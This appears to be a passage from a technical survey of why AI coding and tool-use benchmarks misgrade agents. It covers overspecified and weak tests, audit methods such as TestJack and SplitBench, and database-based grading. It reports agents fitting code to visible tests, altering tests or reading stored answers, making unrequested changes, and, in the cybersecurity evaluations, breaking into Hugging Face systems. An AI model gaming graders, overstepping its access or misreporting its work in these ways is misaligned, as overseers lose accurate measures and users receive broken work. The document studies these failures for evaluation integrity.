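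Loosening a test lets more patches pass, whether or not they are correct, so as a control Aggarwal and Hu asked the model to loosen tests that neither judge had faulted. One version required it to loosen something, and the other let it decline. They also ran the version that allowed declining on the flagged tasks, without showing the model the judges' findings.

| Instructions to the model | Flagged tasks: patches that then passed | Unflagged tasks: patches that then passed |
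|---|---|---|
| Loosen, using the judges' findings | 61% of 2,186 | – |
| Loosen something in any case (forced control) | – | 29% of 417 |
| Loosen only if needed, without the findings | 49% of 2,186 | 0% of 417 |

The forced control yielded 120 passes, and 96 of them came from only five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read a few patches from each of the five. In four, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered. Many of the control passes were therefore probably false acceptances, and the 61% must include some too. The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks because Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so when it left the unflagged tests unchanged, it was partly repeating its own judgment.

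If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks out of 500. Twenty-eight of the 30 would change rank, by as many as ten places, and the submission in third place would come first. These are upper limits, but *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) cites a separate automated audit with similar results. Removing flawed tasks from Verified raised the average score by 9.9% and changed the ranking.

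### Should a good engineer have known?

Defenders of the tests reasonably reply that software projects have many unwritten conventions, which a good engineer picks up by reading nearby code. *TestJack* (2026), a method for finding tests that are too weak, starts from the observation that task writers leave out whatever they expect any reader to infer. Defenders argue that an agent that needs every detail spelled out is a worse engineer than one that doesn't, and that a benchmark should measure the difference.

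The reply does weaken the figures from Aggarwal and Hu, because their judges could not see the rest of the code, where a convention might settle a detail that looked open to them. The four sound tasks they wrongly flagged required details such as a particular list order, and nearly all the top submissions chose what the tests expected. The judges were also told to flag a test if it would reject any reasonable repair, even one that few developers would write. So the 23% is the share of tasks in which a correct repair could fail, and correct repairs would usually fail in a smaller share.

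But reading the existing code doesn't help in the worst cases. An engineer can't learn from it that a new function must be named `get_annotation`. In django-16667, the nearby code leads a careful engineer to the answer that the test rejects. The agents in OpenAI's audit of Pro had access to the whole project so that they could distinguish gaps an engineer could fill from real omissions. That review, with a researcher making the final judgement, still found 200 broken tasks.

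### Telling the agent more

A benchmark's builders can keep an overspecified test and add the missing detail to the instructions. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines how much they should disclose. Agents have to guess if the instructions say too little, but too much detail gives away part of the solution, and a higher score may then only mean that the task has become easier.

The paper proposes disclosing only new names that are defined in either the repair or the tests and used in the other. `get_annotation` would qualify, since the repair defines it and the test imports it. A helper function that the tests never use would not, because an agent can name it anything without affecting the result. For each disclosed name, the agent learns what a declaration in the code would contain, such as its location and inputs, but nothing about how it works. One Pro task asks for a function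 that finds a suitable language setting on a computer. The fuller kind of hint for this task also gives the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise, and is thirteen times as long.

On 131 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 69.5% under the narrow rule, which disclosed an average of 1.2 names per task. The broadest rule disclosed 17.2 and the other rules fell in between, but none of them raised the result above 72.5%, so most of the extra names apparently did little to help. Disclosing names can't repair every overspecified test. The "0-0-0" in django-16667 is a value, so an agent given only a list of names would still have to guess it.

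Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro on a similar principle, with 23 engineers who worked for 404 hours. The instructions had to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how to achieve it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. The new wording went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

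In one task, agents had to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to use the folder name when the program couldn't read an application's name. Some agents' programs did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent set-up had solved the task, but all five systems that tried it succeeded once the instructions specified removing the ".app" ending.

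The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. In 141 of these, the main fault was that the instructions left out requirements. The largest group, 247 tasks, had faults in the grading software or the set-up. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain, which suggests that the benchmark was at fault for most of the failures strong models still had on the old version. This measurement is imperfect because the team removed 89 tasks and the models may remember some of the public fixes.

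### Why not simply loosen the tests?

Dan and colleagues refused to change a test to fit the instructions, arguing that a weaker test changes what the benchmark measures. Aggarwal and Hu's results partly support this caution. Their loosened test for pylint-4661 accepts almost any folder with "pylint" in its path. It passes a repair that follows the issue, but it would also pass one that put the data in `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports. Their safeguards could not prevent this, because a loosened test could reject the unrepaired code, as they required, and still accept other wrong versions.

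Changing the instructions can't fix every task either. If a test checks how the developers happened to write their repair, the instructions can make it fair only by giving the repair away. Dan and colleagues discarded such tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports the same problem in SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks used for training, where its audit removed 471 tasks that no rewording could fix. Two families of models agreed on 310 of them. In nearly all the others, a test relied on a private name or an internal part of the program, or checked which internal calls the code made.

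Adding stricter tests brings back the problem of rejecting correct code. The developers of SWE-ABS, a method that generates extra tests to catch wrong patches, applied it to all 500 tasks in Verified. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they inspected the results and found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. They had to revise or remove those tests before using the rest.

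## Why do hidden tests accept wrong code?

Some hidden tests are overspecified, but hidden tests can also be too weak to catch wrong code. Each test runs the code on one input, and test writers can only cover the inputs they think of. Code that handles all of those may still fail on others.

One example comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks that its builders wrote from scratch. In one task, the agent has to extend a small scripting language so that, among other things, `a[::-1] = b` copies the items of list `b` into list `a` in reverse order. In the hidden tests, `b` is always a separate list. *TestJack* describes a solution that passed these tests by copying the items one at a time, which works for separate lists. But when a programmer writes `a[::-1] = a` to reverse a list, the code overwrites items it still has to read, so the list 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 2, 1 instead of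 3, 2, 1.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests per second would need more than 580 years to try them all. Random inputs find common faults but often miss rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of inputs, *n* random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If it affects one input in a thousand, 100 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time.

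Running more tests doesn't help if the test generator never produces the kind of input that triggers the fault. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast code for graphics processors. Its tests fill arrays with random numbers but don't vary other properties, such as the arrays' shape. Zhu and colleagues estimated that this overstated the models' success at writing correct code by 31%.

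### The gap between the tests and the task

TestJack's developers describe the problem with three sets of behaviour:

- *T* is the behaviour that the hidden tests check.
- *P* is the behaviour that the task requires, whether the instructions state it or clearly imply it.
- *G* is the behaviour that the reference solution shows.

On a well-made task, each set lies inside the next: *T* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *G*.

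For the program that crashes on an empty file, the hidden test might check only that the program keeps running when it opens one, which is in *T*. The person who reported the bug also expects to be able to type into the file and save it, which is in *P*. The developers' fix might also display the message "No data", which nobody asked for, so that behaviour is only in *G*.

Passing the tests guarantees only that an attempt shows the behaviour in *T*. A wrong attempt that passes must therefore lack something that is in *P* but not in *T*, such as saving the file. The reference solution's incidental choices, such as the "No data" message, are in *G* but not in *P*, and a test for one of them would reject correct repairs. Anyone who adds tests to catch wrong code therefore has to cover more of *P* without testing the rest of *G*.

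### How TestJack looks for missed requirements

A model could write extra tests from the instructions alone, but it might get the expected output wrong. It could instead look for any difference between the attempt and the reference solution, but many differences are incidental. *TestJack* combines the two approaches. The instructions determine what to test, and the reference solution serves as a check on the test. For each attempt that passed the benchmark, an audit agent built on GPT-5.5 works through the following steps:

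1. It sets up three copies of the project: one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one with neither. A hidden test that passes on the third copy is no evidence that the attempt solved the problem.
2. It splits the instructions into single requirements and notes which of them the hidden tests check.
3. It inspects the attempt for likely faults, including new code that no test runs, signs that the agent fitted its code to the tests, and ordinary bugs.
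4. For each suspected fault, it writes a test of the requirement at stake.
5. It runs the new test on both solutions, and keeps it only if the reference solution passes and the attempt fails.
6. A second agent, the reviewer, compares the remaining tests with the instructions and discards any that demand something the instructions don't. It must not use the reference solution to infer requirements.

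If at least one test survives, the attempt counts as *refuted*.

In a SWE-Bench Pro task about Navidrome, a music server, the agent had to make the server keep track of the image files for each album. The instructions explicitly required a new database column for the file paths. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that found the images but never created the column, so the server had nowhere to store their paths. The only hidden test checked that the code could find a file called "cover.jpg" in a folder, and it ran just 6.7% of the lines the model had added. TestJack's new test ran the project's own database set-up and checked for the column, which was there with the reference solution but not with the model's code. Some of Navidrome's older tests would also have caught the mistake, but the benchmark didn't run them.

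TestJack audited 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models and showed that 1,545 (34.4%) were wrong. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate over all 8,862 attempts from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
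| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 35.4% → 16.5% |

The overall figure depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied four fifths of the refuted attempts. For the other four benchmarks combined, the share is 18.6%.

DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon use tests written to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from pull requests, yet these two benchmarks have the highest shares of refuted attempts. This may be partly because their tasks are long and so have more requirements that the tests could leave unchecked. If the tests leave ten requirements unchecked and an agent has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, it will miss at least one in about 40% of its attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

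Missing a single requirement, even a minor one, is enough to refute an attempt. In one DeepSWE task, agents wrote a store for cookies, the small pieces of data that websites keep on a visitor's device. The instructions said to send "secure" cookies only over HTTPS, an encrypted connection. Claude Opus 4.8's code also sent them over WSS, which is also encrypted, and a TestJack test rejected it. The code broke the instruction as written, but this is a much smaller fault than a missing database column.

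### How reliable are the refutations?

The method assumes that the three sets are nested, but the previous section showed that they often aren't. An overspecified test checks behaviour outside *P*. TestJack's refutations remain valid because it examines only attempts that passed, but for the same reason it can't find correct attempts that the tests rejected. In the score formula, removing every false acceptance leaves *p*(1 − *r*), where *p* is the true success rate and *r* is the share of correct attempts that the tests reject. So even if TestJack found every wrong pass and made no mistakes, 33.2% would still underestimate the true success rate. If the hidden tests rejected 10% of correct attempts, for example, the true rate would be about 37%.

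The reference solution may also lack some required behaviour. It will then fail a new test for that behaviour, and TestJack will discard the test. Attempts with the same fault go unnoticed, so the number of refutations is too low.

TestJack's weakest point is that a model decides what the task requires. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) had people make this decision. They generated tests to expose differences in behaviour between the reference solution and the passing patches of three agents on SWE-bench Verified, and found differences in 29.6% of the patches. They then inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged only 28.6% of them to be certainly wrong. They could not reach a clear verdict on most of the others. TestJack avoids some of these doubtful cases by starting from the instructions, but its reviewer agent still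 has to make a kind of judgement that people found difficult.

If most of the models that passed a task skip a requirement that the instructions only imply, TestJack treats the omission as a fault in the instructions rather than in the attempts. One DeepSWE task asks for a flag that shows whether a log window is following the newest entries, but doesn't define the flag's value when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution sets it to false, and all 30 audited attempts set it to true. Blaming the instructions seems right here. But the rule would also excuse a real mistake that most models make, and TestJack acknowledges that agents may recognise a requirement and skip it anyway.

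A cheaper version of the method, which audits only a few attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, gives some idea of how uncertain the verdicts are. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted, at 15% of the cost. But it also refuted about 950 attempts that the full audit had not. The developers attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear instructions. If the shared tests are fair, the full audit missed many faults and 34.4% is too low. If they are unfair, the full audit may have relied on similar tests, since both versions use the same kind of audit and review.

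### Strengthening the tests once

Earlier projects added tests to a benchmark once and then applied them to every agent. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. When the reference solution and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. An agent's patch passed the original test, which removed values from both coordinates at the same points, but stopped with an error when only one coordinate had missing values.

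UTBoost found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the tests it added exposed 92 wrong patches. It also found that the benchmark's harness, which reads test results from a text log, misread entries that ran over several lines. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches, some of which the new tests had also caught. Together the two corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, but both fell to 53.6%.

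*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) first adds tests for code near the fix that the original tests never run. A model then writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests, and SWE-ABS adds tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) from the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the second-place agent took the lead with 65.4%.

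Some of those rejections may be unfair. As the previous section noted, the developers found 53 tasks whose new tests were tied to the reference patch. The example they use to introduce the method is also debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database program. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The new test supplies a password that isn't text, and 25 agent patches can't handle it. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords. A careful engineer might handle them anyway, but it is unclear whether this behaviour belongs to *P* or only to *G*.

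On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS rejects 19.8% of passing patches and TestJack rejects 7.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because TestJack examined attempts by a single newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TestJack also ran SWE-ABS on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, where SWE-ABS caught only about a tenth of the attempts that TestJack's own audit had refuted. This comparison favours TestJack because it treats TestJack's verdicts as correct. TestJack argues that tests written in advance can't cover every way an agent will go wrong.

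One advantage of a fixed set of tests for a leaderboard is that every agent faces the same tests. TestJack's full audit writes tests for each attempt's suspected faults, so two solutions with the same fault can receive different verdicts. The cheaper version shares tests between attempts, which makes the comparison fairer but also means that any unfair test affects every agent.

### Patches that stop the crash but leave the flaw

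Weak tests are especially dangerous in computer security, where a patch that appears to work can leave a system open to attack. Many benchmarks for security repairs test the agent's patch with a *proof of concept*, an input known to trigger the flaw. The patch passes if this input no longer crashes the program.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, compared this check with a broader one. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C/C++, Go or Rust. They checked each of the agents' patches with the proof of concept and the project's existing tests, and then with the new tests the developers had added with their own fix.

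One of the bugs was in `range`, a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP treated a non-text value as text. One possible patch reports an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash but also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, a mix of number and text that PHP is meant to accept. The patch passes PHP's existing tests and fails only the test that came with the developers' fix.

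| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7's patches stopped the crash for 101 of the 112 bugs, but 33 of those patches failed the developers' tests. About 95% of the model's patches passed the existing tests, so those tests hardly helped to identify the 33 that failed.

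In Le and colleagues' figures, the pass rate on the developers' tests improved by 17 points between the oldest and newest models, and the crash rate improved by 12.5. The gap between the two is still large, but it has narrowed. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the pass rate improves much more slowly than the crash rate.

Some of the 33 patches may be correct. The developers' tests come from the same kind of source as SWE-bench's, so some probably require details that the bug report didn't specify. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some tests may be too narrow and treat the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. The PHP patch is clearly wrong because it breaks a documented use of the function, but the study doesn't establish how many of the others are also clearly wrong.

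Other researchers have found that checks on security patches are too weak. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that none of the recent automated repair systems checks its patches against the tests that came with the developers' fix. *PatchBench* (2026) found that agents often suppress a crash by changing one of the functions listed in the crash report, when the cause is elsewhere. The benchmark therefore uses flaws whose real fix is outside those functions.

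### When agents work towards the grader

The false acceptance rate *a* in the score formula depends on both the test suite and the kinds of wrong answers the agent produces. The agent's wrong answers change when it knows something about the grader.

Le and colleagues tested this on 62 bugs in Go projects by showing an agent the proof of concept for each bug, a short readable program. The agent could then check whether it had stopped the crash, and the share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. Its pass rate on the developers' tests, which it hadn't seen, rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

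An agent that can run the hidden tests can keep trying until a version passes. If each wrong version has a 5% chance of passing, and the versions are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent's versions are rarely independent, and feedback from the tests also helps it write correct code, so the real effect may be smaller or larger.

In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), Microsoft researchers studied what agents build when they have this kind of access. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 a working data table written for the web framework React. The agents had to rebuild it for another framework, Angular, as a library of parts that other programmers could reuse. The researchers then graded the result with 222 tests, which operated the table on a demonstration page and checked that it behaved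 like the original.

In six of the 18 runs, the agents had no access to the tests, and their libraries passed between 148 and 189 of them. In the other 12, the agents could run the tests as they worked but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. The agent in the twelfth never ran the tests and scored 161.

The researchers then checked whether the libraries contained four of the table's main functions, including sorting and resizing columns. In seven of the 12 runs, at least one function was either missing from the library or present but unused, because the agent had written it directly into the demonstration page. When the researchers disabled the library's resizing code in one of these runs, all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a run where the page did use the library. One agent built no library,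 only a single file of 1,758 lines, and still scored 221.

The tests were fair, since a correct library would have passed all 222. But they could only check how the table behaved on a page, not whether another programmer could reuse its parts. Reuse was in *P* but outside *T*. The instructions for half of the 12 runs described the tests as a development aid, not the goal. GPT-5.5 still moved functions out of the library in two of its three runs under those instructions.

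This was a small study of one task, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. Access to the tests also helped, because the libraries built without it lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. A customer who only needed a working table would have been better off with the agents that ran the tests, but one who needed the library might have received nothing usable from them.

Training can make false acceptances more common. Developers increasingly train models on attempts that pass a benchmark's tests, and Le and colleagues warn that training on each false pass makes the model more likely to produce similar patches. The problem is worst when the model is weak. In the first section's example, an agent completed only 5% of tasks, and about three quarters of its passes were false, so a model trained on those passes would learn mostly from failures.

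A model can fit code to a test without intending to. In a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, code had to move readers' notes between records and count the notes it couldn't move. When there was a conflict, GPT-5.6 Sol's code always reported one failure, however many notes couldn't be moved. The hidden test contained only one such note, so the code passed. TestJack's developers showed that the code was wrong but made no claim about the model's intent, partly because the instructions included an example with "one failure".

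### Keeping the agent away from the grader

An agent may also gain access to the grader. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them, because the benchmark didn't properly protect its tests. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Grades the Agent?* that SWE-Lancer grades the work on the same machine the agent worked on.

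Houlamy and colleagues cite cases in which agents altered tests or read stored answers without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for material related to their tasks.

Moving the grader to another machine solves only part of the problem, because a code repair has to run before anyone can test it. In most benchmarks, the agent's code runs in the same environment as the tests, and the grader trusts the results that this environment reports. Houlamy and colleagues therefore built SplitBench, which divides the work into three parts:

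- The agent works in its own environment. When it finishes, SplitBench copies its work out.
- The agent's code runs in a fresh environment for each test or group of tests. This environment receives the inputs but never the expected answers.
- A separate trusted program holds the expected answers, compares them with the outputs and gives the verdict.

In the DeepSWE task about lists, the language must also return "ace" for `"abcdef"[::2]`, which picks every second letter. Under SplitBench, the trusted program sends the expression to the test environment and receives the output. Only the trusted program has the expected answer, so the agent's code can't look it up or mark itself as correct.

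Houlamy and colleagues used coding agents to convert 180 of the 202 tasks in DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The median cost was about $10 per task. SplitBench's grades matched the original ones on 98.7% of attempts, so the separation rarely changed the result for agents that tried to solve the tasks.

They also asked agents to pass the converted tasks dishonestly. The agents could read the grading code but not the expected answers. SplitBench rejected 75% of these attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests in the original tasks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench. Separation keeps an agent from forging a verdict, but it doesn't add missing tests. The solution that turned 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 1 would still pass, because no test checks in-place reversal.

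## Should API calls be graded by the calls or by their result?

Hidden tests suit code because a grader can run a program on new inputs. When an agent is asked to change a booking through an API, a grader can instead check the calls the agent made or the state of the database afterward. Benchmark builders have used both methods, which differ in the correct attempts they reject and the wrong ones they accept.

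### One booking, three graders

Suppose a passenger wants to move a flight to 12 May and add two checked bags. The reference solution makes two calls that change the database, `move_flight(date="12 May")` and `add_bags(number=2)`. A grader can compare an attempt with this solution in three ways:

- *Call matching* looks for each reference call among the agent's calls, with the same function name and the same arguments. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of how well models call functions, relies mainly on this method, although it also compares the state of a simulator on longer tasks.
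- *Sequence matching* requires the same calls in the same order, with no others.
- An *end-state check*, the method of τ-bench and its successors, ignores the calls and compares the final database with the one that the reference calls produce.

| What the agent did | Correct? | Call matching | Sequence matching | End-state check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved the flight, then added two bags | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
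| Added two bags, then moved the flight | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Moved the flight, then added one bag twice | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Moved the flight, added two bags, then added a third | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Moved the flight, added two bags and wrongly said they were free | No | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The end-state check errs only on the false statement about the price, which left no trace in the database.

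*Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with the example of filling a tank. If the reference call is `fillTank(amount=20)`, an agent that adds 10 twice fails strict call matching, even though the tank ends up equally full. An agent that adds 20 and then another 10 has made the reference call, but the tank holds the wrong amount.

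One benchmark of 145 tasks on live Korean government APIs scores the calls separately from the outcome. The two scores can rank models differently. GPT-5.1 scored 0.59 for its calls and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, but Sonnet solved 47% of the tasks at the first attempt and GPT-5.1 solved 37%. The score for calls also rewards short trajectories, so call matching may not explain the whole reversal.

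Call matching takes less work to set up than an end-state check, which needs a simulated system that responds to every call an agent might make. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. AppWorld's developers spent 14 months writing about 60,000 lines of code for the simulator and 40,000 for the benchmark itself.

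Chuang and colleagues at PayPal replace the database with a language model, which reads the record of the conversation and tool calls and infers what a real database would now contain. A second model compares this inferred state with the expected one. Its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. This approach saves most of the engineering work, but the first model may infer the wrong state, which can lead to a wrong grade.

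### Which differences between databases matter?

Following τ-bench, Kim and colleagues compare end states by computing a *hash* of each, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data change. If the hashes match, the states are the same, but a mismatch could come from a wrong flight or from a detail that nobody cares about.

A later extension of τ-bench to banking had this problem. The database it compared included a log of the agent's tool use, so an agent could fail for making an extra look-up. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, ran one task's reference calls and then added a harmless look-up of the customer's accounts. The old version of the benchmark failed this attempt, although no bank record had changed. The repaired version passes it and still fails an agent that opens an account nobody requested.

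Free text causes similar trouble, because two employees can describe the same fault in different words. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) contains 420 office tasks in Chinese, 104 of which require the agent to write such text into the database. Its grader compares the structured fields exactly but leaves 24 named text fields to a model judge, which rejects invented facts and missing content but ignores differences in wording.

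*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) praises τ-bench's database comparison for "eliminating subjectivity in outcome assessment". The comparison gives the same verdict every time, but somebody had to choose the target state, and that choice can be wrong. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a corrected edition, τ-Bench Verified, has since repaired.

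*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure for finding such tasks in the airline half. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each review the full record of a failed attempt, the airline's policy and the answer key. They attribute the failure to the benchmark only if the agent obeyed the written policy, reasonably did what the passenger wanted, and failed because of a fault in the specification or the answer key. Opus 4.5's upgrade of the basic economy passenger would probably meet all three conditions, but the procedure settles the case only for people who accept the written policy as the whole standard.

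Keren and colleagues also built a harder extension of τ²-bench, because leading models were passing nearly all of the original. They generated plausible sequences of calls and had a language model write a customer's request around each one. They then made the simulated customers vaguer and less cooperative and added misleading records, such as a flight on the right route with no seats left. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the three parts of the original benchmark and between 28% and 61% on the extension.

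To check that a new task was solvable, they had an agent attempt it with the reference calls as hints, shuffled and with some details hidden. A success proves that an agent can reach the target state, but not that this is the only acceptable state, and a vaguer request may allow several. Some of the fall in Gemini's scores could therefore come from the end-state check rejecting correct work.

### Passing without doing anything

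If the passenger only has a question, or asks for something the policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged. An end-state check then passes any agent that leaves it unchanged, whether the agent answers well, answers badly or never replies.

This is how Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In one of these tasks, a passenger asks to cancel a flight and get a refund. The grader doesn't require any particular text in the reply, so an agent that says nothing passes.

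In 2025, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reported results for 14 models on 50 public airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54%, GPT-5 at medium effort 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. The do-nothing agent would have beaten GPT-5. It can never change a booking, so it is not the better service agent, but it also never makes a forbidden change.

These scores are a poor measure of how often the models did useful work. The do-nothing agent passed 19 of the 50 tasks, and the other 31 required some action or answer. Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, so it completed between 8 and 27 of those 31, depending on how many of the 19 it passed. Counting only tasks that an agent passes on every repeated attempt doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that does nothing passes the same 19 tasks every time.

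A benchmark's builders can find this fault in minutes by running a do-nothing agent themselves.

### What the agent told the customer

τ-bench can check the reply as well as the database, but Keren and colleagues note that most tasks leave this check out of the main score. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) adds two separate audits for τ-bench, one of what the agent did and one of what it said about the policy. The second would catch an agent that moved the flight correctly but told the passenger that all changes are free.

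In OfficePrism, an attempt passes only if the database is right and a model judge finds that the interaction supports the expected answer. On tasks that only ask for information, the database check confirms that the agent changed nothing, and the judge looks for the answer. An agent that changed nothing and never replied would therefore pass the database check but fail the judge's.

Liu and colleagues tested 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface. The median pass rate was 82.6% when only the database had to be right and 67.9% when the reply had to be right too. For a typical combination, roughly one attempt in seven left the database in the right state but failed on the reply, though the exact share depends on the judge's accuracy.

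### Extra changes that nobody requested

The end-state check in the booking example caught the third bag because it compared the whole database. Many graders check only for the requested change and would have passed that attempt. But comparing everything also rejects attempts with harmless differences.

SABench, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced in October, handles this by listing the permitted changes separately from the goal. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. A script extracts every successful change from the agent's trajectory and records which object and fields it affected. It then replays the changes to check whether they achieved the goal, and flags any that aren't on the permitted list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. An agent that sends the reply and also comments on the company's internal ticket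 achieves the goal, but the comment is flagged because it wasn't permitted.

Eleven models attempted each task once. They achieved the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs and made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2%. About half of the runs with such changes affected people outside the organisation, for example through a stray email.

Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. This figure is easy to misread because about three quarters of the violations behind it come from 45 tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, the user might ask the agent to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one, and any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorised. These tasks have no goal condition, so every run on them counts as having achieved the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs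 that achieved the goal included an unauthorised change, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 6.4%.

A grader that checked only whether the agent achieved the goal would have given GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 almost the same score, since they succeeded in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs. But DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

Reasonable people can disagree about what a user has permitted. When three outside annotators reviewed a sample of changes, they reached a clear majority on 78 and no majority on others. The majority matched the benchmark's verdict on 72 of the 78. Of 13 supposedly ambiguous tasks, they agreed that the agent needed to ask for clarification on only 10. A more lenient rule that counts only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the violation rate from 15.2% to 7.6%, but large differences between models remain.

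A stricter agent may not be more useful, either. When the researchers told three of the models to confirm changes before making them, violations fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals the models achieved also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

In a July audit, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) measured how often graders of tool use disagree with people. Three experts reviewed attempts at 496 tasks from four benchmarks, made by Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and by MiniMax M2.7 on the other three. The experts saw the request, every tool call and its output, the changes to the environment and the final reply. They resolved their disagreements by discussion or adjudication.

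| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 | Compares calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| τ²-bench, retail | Compares databases and checks the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | A model checks the reply for expected claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | A model writes criteria and applies them | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |
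| Total | | 496 | 92 (18.5%) |

Grades from the two benchmarks that rely mainly on scripts differed from the experts' judgments on 16% of tasks, compared with 22% for the two that rely on model judges. This is weak evidence that scripts are more accurate, because the benchmarks also used different tasks.

Some of the scripts compared parts of the state unrelated to the request, or accepted only the reference path. Others had a wrong reference answer, searched the reply for a fixed string, or calculated the score from checks that didn't cover the task. The model judges sometimes credited work the agent hadn't done, or graded the final answer without checking how the agent got it. Their criteria also changed between runs, and some of the grading code differed from the published description.

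On 50 of the BFCL tasks, for example, the benchmark marked 25 attempts as failures, 20 of them because the simulator's final state didn't match the expected one. Some of those agents had left out a required action. Others had produced a state that differed only in punctuation or in an irrelevant field, or had been stopped before they could correct a mistake. The audit doesn't include a count for each kind.

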